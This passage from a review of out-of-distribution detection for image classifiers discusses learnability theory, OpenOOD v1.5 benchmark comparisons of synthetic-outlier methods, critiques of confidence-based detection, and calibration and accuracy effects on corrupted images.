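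The highest-ranked images may simply be familiar ones that nobody would call outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider both cases where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap and cases where they don't. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the best detector in a chosen family as the number of examples grows, at one guaranteed rate for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. Ordinary supervised learning can meet such a standard whatever the distribution, but OOD detection can't if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap.

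Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-sized image can take about $10^{7398}$ different values, so the result gives little practical assurance. Their more useful results cover restricted settings. For example, detection is learnable for far OOD inputs, which differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

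*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive when the definition of learnability no longer requires a uniform guarantee. In learning theory, dropping this requirement lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. The paper also gives algorithms for every learnable case.

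In this theory, a program that makes outliers from the training data is part of the learning algorithm. It adds an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs exist, but no information about them. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the assumption is that they will be near the edge of the CIFAR-10 data. With Stable Diffusion, the assumption is better informed, at least for web photographs, because the model was trained on them.

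### How synthetic outliers rank on a common benchmark

Most of the results in the previous sections come from the inventors of each method, who chose their own networks and test data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under common conditions. Jingyang Zhang, who led this project, also led the work on MixOE. They tuned each method on validation outliers and ensured that neither these nor the training outliers shared classes with the test data. Earlier studies had often chosen settings using the test data itself. The first version of OpenOOD let training and test outliers share classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

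The table shows AUROC (%) for near and far data, averaged over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| Energy, no outliers | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

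VOS performed almost the same as the energy score of an ordinary network. Its virtual outliers made a visible difference only on far data for CIFAR-100, where they added 1.5 points. NPOS did better than plain confidence on near data for CIFAR-10 (89.8%) but worse for CIFAR-100 (78.4%) and ImageNet-200. Several methods that use no outliers beat both VOS and NPOS on CIFAR-10. One of them, which scores each test image by its distance to the nearest training features, reached 90.6% on near data and needs no special training.

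MixOE gained less than a point over plain confidence on near data for both CIFAR sets, so its success on birds and cars didn't carry over. RegMixup gained about one point on near and far data for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. VOS and NPOS have no results for the full ImageNet because training them took more computing resources than the researchers had.

Outlier exposure has the best near scores in the table, but *OpenOOD v1.5* gives reason for caution. The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers come from ImageNet, as does TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. On far data for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did worse than plain confidence.

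The choice of test data can make a method look better than it is in other ways. The benchmark leaves out two popular collections of resized images because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect. For some near images, the correct answer is debatable. CIFAR-100 contains leopards, and Zhang and colleagues ask in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* whether a classifier trained on cats should reject a leopard or classify it as a cat.

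*OpenOOD v1.5* reports AUROC, AUPR, FPR95 and accuracy, but not ECE or MMC. This is the largest gap for calibration, because a method could rank first and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further and argue that a better benchmark wouldn't help. A classifier's confidence concerns which known class an input belongs to, which is a separate question from whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier can be confident about an input from another distribution and unsure about one from the training distribution.

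Many ImageNet photographs are ordinary members of the dataset but contain objects from several classes, so classifiers are unsure which label to give. Confidence separated these photographs from images of classes absent from ImageNet with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network trained on ImageNet was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about images of its own classes. Averaged over 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 66.5%.

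Li and colleagues ran a small test of a natural fix, an extra class for "none of these". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Defenders of OOD detection argue, among other things, that outlier training works in practice, and the critique's own experiments partly support this. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of its test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the photographs used as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues say the network learns heuristics that carry over to unseen data, which their results for emojis support, and they never claimed to model everything unfamiliar.

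Another answer is to use larger pretrained models, which have richer features. On ImageNet-OOD, a newer test set of images from ImageNet's wider collection that match none of the 1,000 standard classes, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 77.4% for a 50-layer ResNet and 56.2% for the largest model tested. *OpenOOD v1.5* also found that DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images, beat a conventionally trained model of the same size in every detection test. Li and colleagues object that the improvement is very slow. They trained a linear classifier on the largest model's features, using both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect.

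But that floor applies only to features that are already fixed. Training on outlier images can change the features, as it did in Bitterwolf and colleagues' shared network on CIFAR-10, so the critique doesn't rule out progress that way. It applies most strongly to outliers built in the classifier's own feature space. If dogs and cats already coincide there, sampling around the cats can't produce outliers that separate them from the dogs.

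### Blurred images that still have a right label

Training for low confidence has a drawback for images whose appearance has changed but whose class has not, such as a blurred photograph of a truck.

Somewhat lower confidence would be welcome on images damaged by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on clean photographs and on versions damaged in these ways. Accuracy fell from 96.2% on the clean photographs to 69.8% on the damaged ones, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.015 to 0.148. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on the damaged photographs only to 0.107.

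If overconfidence accounts for the whole calibration error, the classifier's average confidence on the damaged images was about 0.85. Lowering it to 0.70 would remove the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lowering it to 0.30 would make the classifier underconfident by 0.40, and a uniform output would make it underconfident by 0.60. Training on outliers could therefore improve or worsen calibration on damaged images, depending on how much it lowers confidence on them.

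*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found that training on outliers helped both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which keep a probability distribution over their weights, on corrupted images. Under heavy corruption, they became competitive with ensembles, the strongest method in the comparison. Adding a reject class, an extra "none of these" output, was the best variant for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it had a higher ECE on corrupted images than the other variants. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that corruption moves an image closer to the outliers, so the network shifts probability to the reject class even though the image still belongs to a known class. The paper suggests measuring calibration only on images to which the network gives a low reject probability.

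Accuracy is a greater worry. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then tested both versions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other collections of photographs of the same classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Their outliers came from ImageNet, as did many images in one of the two other collections, so the network may have learned to treat images that resemble ImageNet's as outliers. Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, whereas *OpenOOD v1.5* recorded a drop of only about 0.4 points with the same kind of network and outliers.

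Even without outlier training, detectors flag many images of known classes as unfamiliar because the images look different. When *OpenOOD v1.5* also counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known ImageNet classes as familiar, the AUROC of plain confidence on near-OOD data fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

Giving the altered images their proper labels avoids this problem. RegMixup, which blends images and keeps a share of each original label, raised accuracy on that wider set of familiar images from 54.4% to 55.6%. AugMix, which trains on distorted copies under their original labels, raised it to 57.5% and also improved the near AUROC to 63.1%. By contrast, Vernekar and colleagues trained their classifier to reject speckled digits that were still legible.
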